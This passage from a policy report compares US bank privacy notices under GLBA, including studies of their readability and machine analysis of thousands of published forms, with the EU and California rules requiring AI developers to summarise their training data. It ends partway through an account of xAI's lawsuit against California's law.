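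Because Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosures are useless, the two circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data, so that colleagues could judge the method without knowing the outcome. That protects against one kind of bias but doesn't show how widely the result applies. Their subjects saw one disclosure while trying to do something else, and couldn't choose another survey with a better policy. The shoppers in the malls had two notices in front of them and a question they could answer only by using the notices. Both findings can be true if good design helps people using a notice to decide something but does little for people trying to get past it.

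A third study suggests that even careful reading isn't always enough. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler gave 1,441 American users of email and social media excerpts from the policies of Google and Facebook. Some saw an older text, too vague to describe the companies' practices properly, and others saw an explicit one. Both groups gave the same answers, despite evidence that they had read closely. Many thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the text was vague. Readers apparently relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do.

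Ben-Shahar (2017) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that simplified disclosures would not change the behavior of consumers or the companies collecting their data. His experiment with Chilton supports the claim about consumers but did not study companies. Swire's account of banks that changed their practices while writing their notices is evidence, though mostly anecdotal, against the claim about companies.

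*Disclosure as Distribution*, a law review article, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider show that disclosure rarely achieves all its aims, which is different from showing that it fails. Informing eight customers in 100 may be worthwhile if the notice is cheap, or if banks care about losing those eight. Whether that justifies the cost depends on what lawmakers would have done instead, which can't be learned from testing readers.

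### The privacy nutrition label

Patrick Kelley, Cranor and colleagues thought designers should replace the text instead of polishing it. Starting in the late 2000s, they developed a privacy "nutrition label" for websites, a short standard grid modeled on the panel on food packages, with a link to the full policy. They refined it through focus groups, laboratory sessions and online studies. They asked people for their opinions and measured how accurately they answered questions, how quickly they found information, and how easily they compared two policies.

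A later study tested the label in a setting closer to a real decision, asking people to pick apps for a friend with a new Android phone. They chose between two similar apps in each of six categories, and one app in each pair asked for more access to the phone's data. People who saw a "Privacy Facts" label on the download screen chose the less intrusive apps more often than people who did not. A well-known brand or a high rating weakened the effect.

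This answers part of Ben-Shahar and Chilton's challenge, because here a clearer disclosure did change what people chose. The label appeared at the moment of choice, beside a similar product that scored better on the same measure. A bank customer usually gets the form after choosing the bank, and never sees a competitor's form unless they look for it. But the participants were playing a role, and choosing an app for an imaginary friend had no consequences for them. In 2013 Cranor listed both labels as promising research that nobody was using. Apple and Google have since added privacy labels to their app stores.

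### Readers of training-data disclosures

None of these experiments showed readers a description of training data, so they apply to the EU summary and the California notice only by analogy. Expert grading of published summaries doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how fully a developer has answered, not what a reader learns.

The analogy is weakest on whether people will read the disclosure. A bank sends its form to millions of people who never asked for it, while a novelist who looks up an EU training-data summary already has a question. The difficulties Kleimann found in interviews are more likely to recur, because someone who doesn't know what a web crawl is, or what other developers collect, has no more context for a developer's answers than Kleimann's participants had for a bank's.

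The form would also need separate tests for different readers, because it could work well for one and badly for another. A novelist looking for a single fact would be doing the kind of task for which the short sample clauses worked better than the table. A company choosing between two AI models would have to weigh several answers together, as the shoppers did when they chose a bank, and the table worked better for that.

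Levy and Hastak's method would transfer easily to AI training data. Researchers could invent three developers whose data practices differ in known ways, write their summaries in several formats, and ask people which developer had used the most personal data and why. They should include one developer that uses a lot of personal data but offers many ways to object, to see whether readers again mistake a long list of opt-outs for a sign that a developer uses less data.

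## What thousands of published bank notices show

Few customers see two banks' forms side by side, as the shoppers in the mall survey did. But every bank that uses the form answers the same questions in the same words, so a computer program can compare thousands of banks. Researchers did this in 2013, 2016 and 2025, and congressional auditors examined a smaller set in 2020. The first studies mostly show what a fixed format makes possible, while the later ones show how much of a bank's data use now falls outside the form.

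### Reading notices by machine

Before 2009, researchers had to read privacy notices one at a time, so their samples were small. Hochhauser's sample had 60 notices. Sheng and Cranor (2006) followed the policies of 50 financial institutions in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*.

The form removed that limit. Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues (2013), in *Are They Actually Any Different?*, started from a directory kept by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The directory listed a web domain for 6,701 institutions. For each one, their program used Google to search only that bank's website for the form's title question, with the bank's name filled in, and downloaded everything on the first page of results. It collected 52,564 files in all.

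Most of these files were not privacy notices, so the program searched each one for 25 phrases that appear in every correctly completed form and kept those with at least 21. About 91 percent had four phrases or fewer, 7 percent had 21 or more, and few fell in between, so the program was unlikely to misclassify a file. This left one notice for each of 3,422 institutions. The program then recorded each bank's answers by matching patterns of text. When the researchers checked 50 notices by hand, they found that the program had recorded each section correctly in 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the section.

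The sample omits banks that wrote their own notices, and some that posted the form as a scanned image, which the program could not read. In 2016 Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur published a larger version of the study, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, which covered 6,191 notices.

The regulators designed the form for human readers and did not require a machine-readable file. The news site Vice called machine analysis a side effect of the standard layout. Machine analysis worked because a bank must answer six of the form's seven rows even when it doesn't share data for those reasons. Banks may omit the row on affiliates' marketing in some cases, and 2,255 of the 3,422 institutions did. The program could not determine from a missing row whether a bank had no affiliates or covered their marketing in a separate notice.

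### Differences between similar banks

Not all banks share as much as the law allows. The table shows how many institutions in the 2013 study answered "Yes" to sharing for each reason. Of the 100 banks on a Forbes list of the largest publicly traded ones, the right column covers the 73 whose forms the program could read.

| Reason for sharing | All 3,422 institutions | 73 of the largest banks |
|---|---|---|
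| The bank's own marketing | 1,983 (58%) | 66 (90%) |
| Joint marketing | 834 (24%) | 47 (64%) |
| Affiliates' everyday business: transactions | 711 (21%) | 59 (81%) |
| Affiliates' everyday business: creditworthiness | 291 (9%) | 48 (66%) |
| Affiliates' marketing | 332 (10%) | 47 (64%) |
| Nonaffiliates' marketing | 110 (3%) | 14 (19%) |

Some of the gap between the columns has little to do with attitudes to privacy, because four in ten of all the institutions reported having no affiliates to share with. But Cranor and colleagues also found differences between direct competitors. Of the mortgage lenders, 22 percent shared data for joint marketing without offering an opt-out, and 76 percent didn't share it for that purpose. Of eleven credit card companies that scored well in a customer satisfaction survey, eight shared data for joint marketing and offered no opt-out. The three that did no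 joint marketing were GE Capital, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank, which Minnesota had sued in 1999.

A customer who cared about privacy had a real choice of banks in 2013, but less choice among large ones. Banks with more offices shared more, as did banks that belonged to a holding company.

### Mistakes that a program could catch

The law requires an opt-out for three of the form's seven reasons for sharing data, so a program can look for banks that answered "Yes, we share" and "No, you can't limit this" in one of those rows. Cranor and colleagues found 24 institutions that had done so and checked each form by hand. Nineteen of them denied customers an opt-out from sharing creditworthiness information with affiliates. Only 291 of the 3,422 institutions shared this kind of information at all, so about one in fifteen of the institutions subject to the rule appeared to be breaking it.

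The forms can't show whether these banks refused opt-out requests or only filled in the table wrongly. Either way, the banks told their customers they could not opt out, although the law gave them that right.

Other banks gave answers that made no sense. Fifteen, including Geneva State Bank, wrote "Yes" under "Does [bank's name] share?" and "We don't share" in the next column of the same row. Others answered that they didn't share but that customers could limit the sharing. Merrimac Bank wrote "Yes, if we shared." City Securities, a brokerage, merged three rows into one and added a row about financial advisors who take customer information with them when they leave the firm.

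Nobody could have caught such errors automatically in the notices of 2001, because they had no table to contradict. The team found the problems using only a program and Google, with no power to question banks or inspect their records. They asked why the banks' regulators had not already found them. Part of the answer is how bank examiners choose what to inspect.

### Did banks or customers respond?

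The team also turned its data into a public website, which was running by June 2014. Users could look up their own bank or search for banks that matched their privacy preferences, according to Open Law Lab, a website about legal design. The site filled a gap, because regulators had designed the form for comparing banks but hadn't given customers a way to see the forms side by side.

The site's users could still choose only from what the banks offered. The blog post *See How Your Bank's Privacy Policies Compare* (2014) describes a search for large Florida banks that let customers opt out of every category of sharing. The writer called the site "a great tool, but not a great reality." None of the studies followed the site's users to see whether anyone changed banks.

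In the auditors' 2020 report, three of the ten large banks they interviewed said that fewer than 5 percent of customers had opted out, and three reported rates from 7 to 32 percent. The higher rates are well above most of those from 2001, but they are only weak evidence that the form helped, because the figures are self-reported by six large banks, and large banks already had higher reported rates than other banks in 2001. Consumer and industry groups also told the auditors that few customers opt out.

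The evidence on banks is mixed. According to Cranor and colleagues, Sheng and Cranor's earlier study of 50 institutions found that after GLBA, notices became more complete but sharing with both affiliates and nonaffiliates increased. That counts against Swire's argument that writing a notice makes a bank share less, although some of the increase may be sharing that older notices left out. Sheng and Cranor concluded that large banks and card companies were complying minimally and making full use of the law's exceptions.

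Banks got better at filling in the form. Another team repeated the exercise in 2024 and 2025 and found that almost all banks that owed customers an opt-out offered one. It also reported lower rates of non-compliance than a decade earlier, though its study covered only larger banks. Examiners, lawyers, software vendors and the embarrassment of appearing in a published list could all have contributed to the improvement. A customer who reads "Yes" in the middle column of one of those three rows can now nearly always expect a "Yes" in the right column too.

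### What the form leaves out

In October 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Consumer Privacy*, a review of the form. GAO collected 60 completed forms and interviewed banks, consumer groups and industry groups. It considered the form easier to read than the notices it had replaced, but found that the form gave customers only a limited view of what banks collect and with whom they share it, and that it might be out of date.

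The weakest part of the notice is the list of information a bank collects, which has room for only six of the 24 types on the regulators' menu. A similar list on page two gives five of 34 ways of collecting it. Banks seem to have copied from the top of the menu. In the 2013 study, the five most common entries for how a bank collects information were the first five on the official list. GAO found that 12 of its 60 institutions had left the blank form's sample entries for types of information unchanged, and 22 had left the sample entries for ways of collecting it unchanged.

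Cranor and colleagues had objected more fundamentally that the whole menu is unsurprising, since customers already expect their bank to know things like their account balance. Customers would learn more from a list of only the things they did not expect.

Much of the data collection that customers might not expect has become common since the regulators wrote the menu. The auditors also read banks' online privacy policies and found that banks collect customers' browsing behavior, social media activity, approximate location, and details of their phone or computer. Officials at one bank said it may use social media activity to target advertisements at its customers. None of the menu's 24 terms covers these data, so a bank that wanted to disclose them on the form would have to depart from the official wording and risk losing its safe harbor.

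The form is also vague about who receives the data. One large bank told the auditors that it shares account holders' transactions with a partner company so that customers can earn travel rewards, and that the partner may market its own products to them. The form would show this arrangement only as a "Yes" in one row and a broad category on page two.

GAO recommended that the CFPB work with the other regulators to update the form and consider including fuller information about the companies that receive data. The CFPB neither agreed nor disagreed. Its officials told GAO they hadn't considered reviewing the form because neither industry nor consumer groups had raised concerns about the notices. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the form was working, since people who don't read a notice are unlikely to complain about it.

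GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In May 2021 the CFPB noted that any change would probably require a joint rule from several agencies, and in April 2025 it reported that action would depend on its leadership's rulemaking agenda. In August 2025 the consumer groups EPIC and NCLC (2025) told a House committee that GLBA fails to protect consumers' financial privacy. The GUARD bill of 2026 would change the form by statute.

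### "No" on the form and "yes" elsewhere

GAO's sample was too small to show how often banks' actual practices differ from those disclosed on the form. A much larger study, *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), examined the websites of 2,073 US commercial banks, each with more than $300 million in assets. Together these banks hold 97.3 percent of the assets of all FDIC-insured commercial banks.

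Between October 2024 and January 2025, the team collected every privacy document they could find on each site. They connected through California to see what Californians see, because the state has its own broad privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Many of the bank forms still had layouts that confused ordinary software, so the team used an AI model to read them and checked all the results by hand. Trained readers classified statements about sharing in the other policies.

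Among the banks studied, 1,089 had published only the GLBA notice, while 915 had published the notice and at least one other policy, such as a general website policy, a mobile app policy or a notice for Californians. In all, 45.3 percent of banks had more than one privacy policy. In 2013, Cranor and colleagues visited 50 bank websites, found that only 19 had an online policy besides the form, and worried that short forms were replacing full disclosure. A decade later, many banks were disclosing more, but in documents other than the form.

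Those other documents have no fixed questions, and banks have returned to the old style of notice in them. Taken together, a typical bank's privacy documents require a reading level of about the first year of college. Their median length is about 4,000 words for the hundred largest banks and 769 words for all banks. In their policies, 115 banks promised not to share personal information "except as permitted by law", which sounds strict but allows any legal sharing. The two-page form was more informative for 96 of these banks, which had answered "Yes" on it to at least one kind of sharing for marketing.

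The main finding concerns banks that answered "No" on the form. Of the 915 banks with a GLBA notice and another policy, 505 (55.2 percent) answered "No" to at least one of the four marketing rows and disclosed some related sharing elsewhere. In a later summary Xian and colleagues revised this to 492 banks, or 53.8 percent. The original paper breaks the mismatches down by row:

| Row answered "No" on the form | Banks answering "No" | Disclosed related sharing elsewhere | Of these, disclosed analytics cookies | Of these, disclosed marketing cookies |
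|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own marketing | 460 | 68 (14.8%) | 52 | 14 |
| Joint marketing | 1,123 | 263 (23.4%) | 182 | 89 |
| Affiliates' marketing | 741 | 177 (23.9%) | 114 | 67 |
| Nonaffiliates' marketing | 1,860 | 494 (26.6%) | 333 | 195 |

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. When another company sets the cookie, that company can use it to recognize the same browser later. Analytics cookies mostly help measure how people use a site, and marketing cookies help choose or track advertisements. A bank can appear in both of the last two columns.

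The researchers also used a program to load each bank's website, record every cookie that came from another company, and compare the cookies with a public list of advertising trackers. They found third-party marketing cookies on 1,252 sites, or 60.4 percent. Only 184 of those banks had disclosed marketing cookies in any of their policies.

Xian and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, in which banks answered "Yes" on the form but denied sharing or selling data in another policy. There were 337 of these banks, according to the later summary. They probably restrict sharing only for Californians, whose state law is stricter, which would mean that a bank's policies differ partly because they cover different customers.

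### How many mismatches are contradictions

Xian and colleagues attribute the mismatches behind the 55 percent figure to the narrow scope of GLBA "rather than legal noncompliance." They do not claim that half of these banks lied on a federal form.

Of the 505 banks, 494 answered "No" in the nonaffiliates row, so the headline figure depends almost entirely on that row. The row covers only data that a bank gives to outside companies so they can sell their own products. A bank can truthfully answer "No" while paying an advertising network to promote its own loans or using an outside service to count visits to its website.

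Analytics cookies appear in 333 of those 494 cases. The published figures don't show how many mismatches in this row come from analytics alone, but the number is at most 299, because at least 195 of the banks had also disclosed marketing cookies.

The row on the bank's own marketing is a stricter test, because a bank that answers "No" there denies using customers' data even to advertise its own products. Of the 460 banks that answered "No", 68 disclosed related sharing elsewhere. Their statements about marketing of any kind, as opposed to analytics, total only 34, so at least half of the 68 cases involve analytics alone. At most 34 banks, or 7 percent of the 460, described something elsewhere that looks like a direct contradiction, and some of those cases may concern data that GLBA doesn't cover.

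The method also counts banks unevenly. All but 36 banks answered "No" to at least one of the four rows, so nearly any bank that mentioned cookies in a second policy could be counted as a mismatch, while a bank that published only the form could not, whatever its website did. The study therefore found the most inconsistency among banks that disclosed more, and 993 banks with marketing cookies had disclosed no third-party cookies.

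The cookie result is the more serious of the two because it compares the banks' statements with something the researchers measured, and it does not depend on how one interprets a row of the form. But a marketing cookie on a public web page doesn't prove that an advertiser received anyone's account records. Of the 225 banks that had disclosed marketing cookies, 41 had none when the program visited their sites, so some policies may be boilerplate that nobody checked.

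The researchers treat tracking on a bank's website as outside GLBA, but this is less clear than they suggest. Regulation P lists information collected through an internet cookie among its examples of financial information about a consumer. A bank can reasonably argue that this doesn't apply to a visitor who has no account. The argument is weaker for a customer who logs in to check a balance while an advertiser's cookie is present, a situation the researchers did not test.

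Customers can't be expected to know this, because the form uses "personal information" throughout without explaining that it means information connected with a financial product, and its few examples don't make that limit clear. Someone who sees "No" beside "For nonaffiliates to market to you" will probably conclude that the bank keeps their data to itself. Florian Schaub, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Is your bank keeping your secrets?* (2025) that the notice now often gives an "incomplete if not misleading picture" of what a bank does. A true "No" about one narrow practice can therefore cause the same misunderstanding that led regulators to keep the words "privacy notice" out of the form's title.

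### How a fixed form ages

The form reflects banking in 2009, when banks got their customer data mainly from applications, transactions and credit bureaus. Banks have since moved much of their business to websites and apps, which collect other kinds of data and send it to other companies. The questions on the form did not change, so they left out more and more of what banks did.

The form was hard to update as data practices changed. The safe harbor discourages banks from adding anything on their own, and several agencies must act together to change the official text. California responded to online tracking with a separate law and its own notices, and banks added more documents. Each document can be accurate by its own definitions while the whole set confuses the customer.

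Frequent changes would also have drawbacks, because customers and researchers can compare banks, or one bank in two different years, only while the questions stay the same. The regulators could have reduced this problem by keeping the seven rows for decades and revising the menu of data types every few years, for example to add browsing history or location. Xian and colleagues propose a smaller repair, a statement on the first page that the form covers only financial information.

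Any fixed form for AI training data would become outdated sooner than the bank notice did. The regulators' categories for banks stayed reasonably accurate for perhaps a decade, but AI developers' data sources and training methods have changed much faster than banking did.

### Is "failure" the right word?

Xian and colleagues conclude that their findings call into question whether the notice is achieving its goals. The evidence supports them on the goal of informing customers about everything a bank does with their data. A person who reads only the form will not learn about most online tracking, and seems unlikely to guess that another document exists.

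The record is much better for the sharing that the form covers. Banks that owe customers an opt-out now nearly always offer one, though some make it inconvenient. Of the 367 banks with a GLBA opt-out, 114 accepted requests only by telephone and 43 only by mail. California's law requires an opt-out from the sale of personal data and from sharing it for certain kinds of advertising, but it does not prescribe a layout for the notice. In the same study, 45 banks disclosed such sales or sharing, and 22 of them offered no working way to opt out. The comparison is rough because the California group is small and bank examiners have had much longer to enforce GLBA. Still, it suggests that a table with "Can you limit this sharing?" beside every "Yes" makes a missing opt-out harder to overlook, for both the bank's staff and anyone checking.

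These findings rest on the banks' own statements. The researchers could detect a bank that contradicted itself, but a bank that falsely answered "No" in every document would have passed every test except the one for cookies. None of the studies showed that customers used the form to choose a bank. It is fair to say that the form failed as a complete account of what banks do with personal data, but it succeeded as a standard record of a few kinds of sharing, which outsiders could collect and compare at very little cost. Its regulators left it unchanged for too long.

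## What the European and Californian disclosure rules ask for

The EU requires AI developers to describe their training data on an official form, much as US regulators encourage banks to use one to describe their data sharing. California gives developers a list of topics to cover and leaves the layout to them, as GLBA did for banks in 2001.

### The model and the size of its data

The AI Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, according to an introductory passage of the Act. The European Commission wrote questions for developers based on those phrases after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Developers of free, open-source models must also publish a summary, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

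The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* is seven pages long when blank. It begins with the developer's name and contact details, a representative in the EU if the developer is based elsewhere, the exact version of the model, and the date the model reached the EU market.

The developer then reports how much data of each kind it used, by ticking one of three bands.

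| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Sound | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

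A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. The middle band for text is so wide that a developer that used 2 billion tokens, very roughly the length of 15,000 novels, ticks the same box as one that used 9 trillion, 4,500 times as many. Developers may instead give an approximate figure in another unit, and may leave out datasets that keep changing.

The bands cover the data left after the developer cleans it. If a developer downloads 50 trillion tokens and discards all but 8 trillion, it reports the 8 trillion.

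Beside each band, the developer describes in its own words the type of content, such as fiction, news or computer code. It also gives the month it last collected data and the languages covered, particularly the EU's official ones. It must describe other traits, such as the regions the data came from, only where that is practicable and the information is readily available.

### Where the data came from

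The longest part of the template covers sources, and the amount of detail depends on the kind of source.

Public datasets are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each one that supplies more than 3 percent of all the public-dataset material of one kind, such as text. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that share. A developer that used 200 text datasets of equal size could describe them in general terms without naming any. However, the template forbids splitting up a dataset to get below the threshold.

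This category includes snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. A developer that trained on a snapshot names it, links to it and, if it used only part, explains in general terms how it chose that part, but does not have to list the websites in it. Because the snapshot is public, an outsider can, with some effort, search it for a particular site, but can't tell whether the developer filtered out that site's pages before training.

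Developers disclose least about licensed data. A developer that has bought licenses from rightsholders or their agents answers "Yes" and ticks the kinds of data involved, without naming the licensors. The European Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know because they signed the contracts, but an author whose publisher licensed the book may not know. For other private datasets, such as those bought from a data broker, the developer names only those the public already knows about. It describes the rest in general terms, and should mention whether the content is personal or under copyright.

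The template requires the most detail about websites that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. The developer names its crawlers and states their purpose, when they collected data and what types of site they visited. The developer also describes how the crawlers handled paywalls, passwords and robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a site's owner doesn't want crawled, and lists the domain names (such as example.com) that supplied the most content.

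Three kinds of source remain:

- User data. The developer answers one yes-or-no question about people's interactions with its AI models and another about its other services, such as email or social media. If it used such data, it describes the services. Data that a business customer supplies to tune a model for a specific purpose doesn't count.
- Synthetic data. The developer names any general-purpose model on the market whose output it trained on. If it used an unreleased model, it describes that model, including the model's own training data where this is needed to stop developers from evading the other questions. Without that rule, a developer could train a private model on scraped books, train its public model on the private one's output, and leave the books out of the summary.
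- Everything else, such as paper books the developer scanned, or the ratings that paid workers gave to a model's answers. The developer describes these in its own words.

### Which websites drop off the list

The template's most specific rule covers domain names. A developer must list the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent, up to 1,000 names.

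Suppose Heron AI, a fictional developer, trains a model on text from 100,000 domains. For simple arithmetic, all the sites within each group below are the same size.

| Group of websites | Domains | Words from each | Total words | Listed if Heron is large? | Listed if Heron is small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major news, reference and forum sites | 1,000 | 20 million | 20 billion | Yes | Yes |
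| Regional newspapers, trade magazines, universities | 9,000 | 2 million | 18 billion | Yes | No |
| Clubs, recipe blogs, authors' own sites | 30,000 | 100,000 | 3 billion | No | No |
| Very small sites | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 billion | No | No |

If Heron is a large company, it lists 10,000 of the 100,000 domains it copied from, and those 10,000 supplied 91 percent of the words. If Heron is a small firm, it lists only 1,000, and the domains it leaves out supplied just over half of the words. A regional newspaper would be on the large company's list but not on the small firm's, although Heron copied the same articles in both cases.

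A novelist who posted a 100,000-word novel on her own website is missing from both lists. If she had posted it on a big blogging platform at an address like novelist.example.com, the platform would be on the list but her name would not, because the template counts only the last two parts of the address.

Whether the novelist is listed also depends on what else Heron crawled. Suppose the large company adds 300,000 one-page sites of 500 words each. Its text grows by less than half a percent, but the number of domains rises to 400,000. The top 10 percent is now 40,000 names, which covers the whole third group, including the novelist. Heron used the same words from her site in both cases. So if a site appears on one developer's list but not another's, the second developer may still have used it.

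Sources are also hard to rank when a model is trained on several kinds of data, because there is no obvious way to compare a video site with a newspaper. The template requires only that the list be representative across those kinds.

The European Commission recommends that, when someone with a legitimate interest asks, a developer disclose whether it trained on content from a domain it didn't list. That would answer the novelist's question better than any list, but developers are free to refuse.

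### Copyright opt-outs and illegal content

The last part of the template covers how developers handled the data. EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightsholder has opted out. Developers state whether they have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that includes commitments to respect these opt-outs. They also describe which opt-out signals they honored and which their dataset suppliers honored.

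Rightsholders can learn from these answers which signal to put on their websites before the next crawl, but not whether the developer obeyed it, because the template doesn't cover results, such as the number of sites that opted out.

Developers must also describe in general terms how they kept out illegal material, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The template lists blocklists, keyword searches and AI filters as examples. Developers don't have to explain how they selected data to make the model more capable.

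### Dates, updates and modified models

A model that reaches the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 needs a summary by the day it becomes available. For older models, developers have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they identify and justify each gap. They must post the summary on their website and wherever else they distribute the model. If they continue training the model, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes it.

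If a company modifies another company's model enough to count as the developer of a new one under the Commission's guidelines, its summary covers only the data it added. The summary must name the original model and link to that model's summary, if one exists. Similar rules apply to later versions of a developer's own model. One summary may cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them.

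These rules spare a small company from describing data it never saw, but a reader may have to follow several links to learn what data a single model was trained on. If the original model came out before August 2025, its summary may be missing, because its developer does not have to publish one until 2027.

### A lead for people who already have rights

Banks send the privacy notice to their own customers, and it includes instructions for opting out. The EU summary is for "parties with legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, who already have rights under other EU laws and need information to enforce them.

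The European summary gives copyright holders no new right, and its template has no counterpart to the bank form's column "Can you limit this sharing?" A photographer who finds her website on a domain list has to raise it with the developer herself, and the European Commission suggests mediation or the remedies in existing law. The Commission also decided that developers need not identify individual works, since that would go beyond a summary. The photographer therefore learns that the developer took a lot of content from her site, but not which photographs.

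An accurate summary also does not make the training lawful. A developer that listed its sources correctly would meet the disclosure duty even if it had copied some of them illegally, but it would still have to answer for the copying under copyright or data protection law. Banks are in much the same position under the safe harbor.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind a generative AI system. The version of the statute on the legal website FindLaw lists twelve items that the summary must include:

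1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
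8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing.
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 exempts three types of system: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and those built for national security or defense and available only to a federal body. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines a developer as a person, a company or a state or local agency, and defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and small firms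 are not exempt. Lawyers at the firm Morrison Foerster warn that it also applies to companies that only fine-tune another firm's model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*).

Some of these questions are more direct than the European ones. California requires every developer to disclose whether its data includes personal information or copyrighted work, which the EU template covers only in the descriptions of certain datasets. But copyright automatically protects almost any recent text or photograph, so nearly every developer will answer "yes" to the copyright question, and the answer won't help anyone choose between them.

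The law provides no form, standard wording or fixed size bands. It doesn't define "data point", so one developer might count web pages while another counts words, and their figures for the same data might differ a thousandfold. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says it is unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

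The law firm ECJ raises the related question of whether developers may write one summary for all their datasets. An earlier draft of the bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators weakened this to a "high-level summary". A developer could now argue that it need only list its sources, without saying which source supplied what. ECJ says this reading is arguably contrary to the law's purpose.

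The twelve items are also only a minimum, since the law requires documentation "including, but not limited to" them. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that legislators kept the same twelve items when they amended the section in 2025 and left the list open-ended, so a developer cannot be sure it has written enough.

### A bank row beside its counterparts

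The last row of the bank form covers sharing "for nonaffiliates to market to you". The bank answers yes or no and shows beside that answer whether the customer can refuse. The EU question closest in form is whether the developer trained the model on data from people's interactions with its AI. It also has yes and no boxes, but nothing beside them about refusing. The closest California item is whether the datasets include personal information. The developer answers in its own words, and can write that its data "may include" some.

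The bank's answer covers one use of the reader's own records, the EU answer covers all users together, and the Californian answer covers anyone whose details were in the data. The three rules also differ in how much they rely on each type of answer.

| Type of answer | Bank form | EU template | California notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the bank share for each of seven reasons? | Nine questions, such as "Were crawlers used?" | Six items that start with "whether", with no boxes to tick |
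| Size band | None | Three fixed bands for each kind of data | Number of data points, in ranges the developer chooses |
| List | Social Security numbers and five terms from an official menu | Large public datasets and top domain names | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Free text | Up to 30 extra words on security, and a few details about partners | Types of content, crawler behavior, opt-outs, illegal content | Nearly everything |
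| The reader's choice | "Can you limit this sharing?" | None | None |

A program like the one Cranor and colleagues wrote could collect the nine EU answers from hundreds of summaries. Readers would probably learn little from them about the biggest developers, which use almost every type of source and so would answer "Yes" to most of the questions. The bank form's yes-or-no rows were useful because banks' answers differed.

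The domain list is a better basis for comparison than the free-text answers, which are likely to be as hard to compare as the banks' old notices. Outsiders can check a domain on the list against other evidence, such as the website's own record of visiting crawlers. The bank form has no equivalent list.

### How much a developer must give away

AI developers object mainly that disclosure would reveal too much, whereas banks complained that their form left too much out. Two developers may use the same public web pages and still build very different models, depending on which pages they keep, what other data they buy and how they combine the data. A rival who learned these choices could copy them without paying for the experiments behind them.

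The Commission tried to meet this objection by requiring different levels of detail for different sources. Public datasets are not secret, so developers must name the large ones. Licensing deals are commercially sensitive, so developers only have to confirm that they have some. Developers must list the domain names of the sites they crawled, but not the addresses of individual pages. They do not have to disclose the proportions in which they combined their sources.

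This keeps the mixture of training data secret, but it underserves one of the groups the summary is meant for. Businesses that want to build products on a model need to know what it mostly learned from. Heron could train one model on 90 percent web pages and 10 percent licensed news, and another on the reverse, and tick the same boxes for both. The compromise works better for rightsholders, who need names more than percentages, unless their sites are too small to be listed.

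*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a much longer list would be inadequate, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it is there. For example, the public doesn't know how web crawlers choose which pages to visit first, although research suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites. This criticism applies more to the EU template, which expressly leaves out data selection, than to California's law, which requires developers to explain the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning. But developers want to keep this information secret more than any other.

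### xAI's lawsuit

California's law has no exception for trade secrets. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets.

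In January xAI requested a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning on xAI's three constitutional arguments.

xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, by forcing it to publish trade secrets. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written about AI companies in general. It hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

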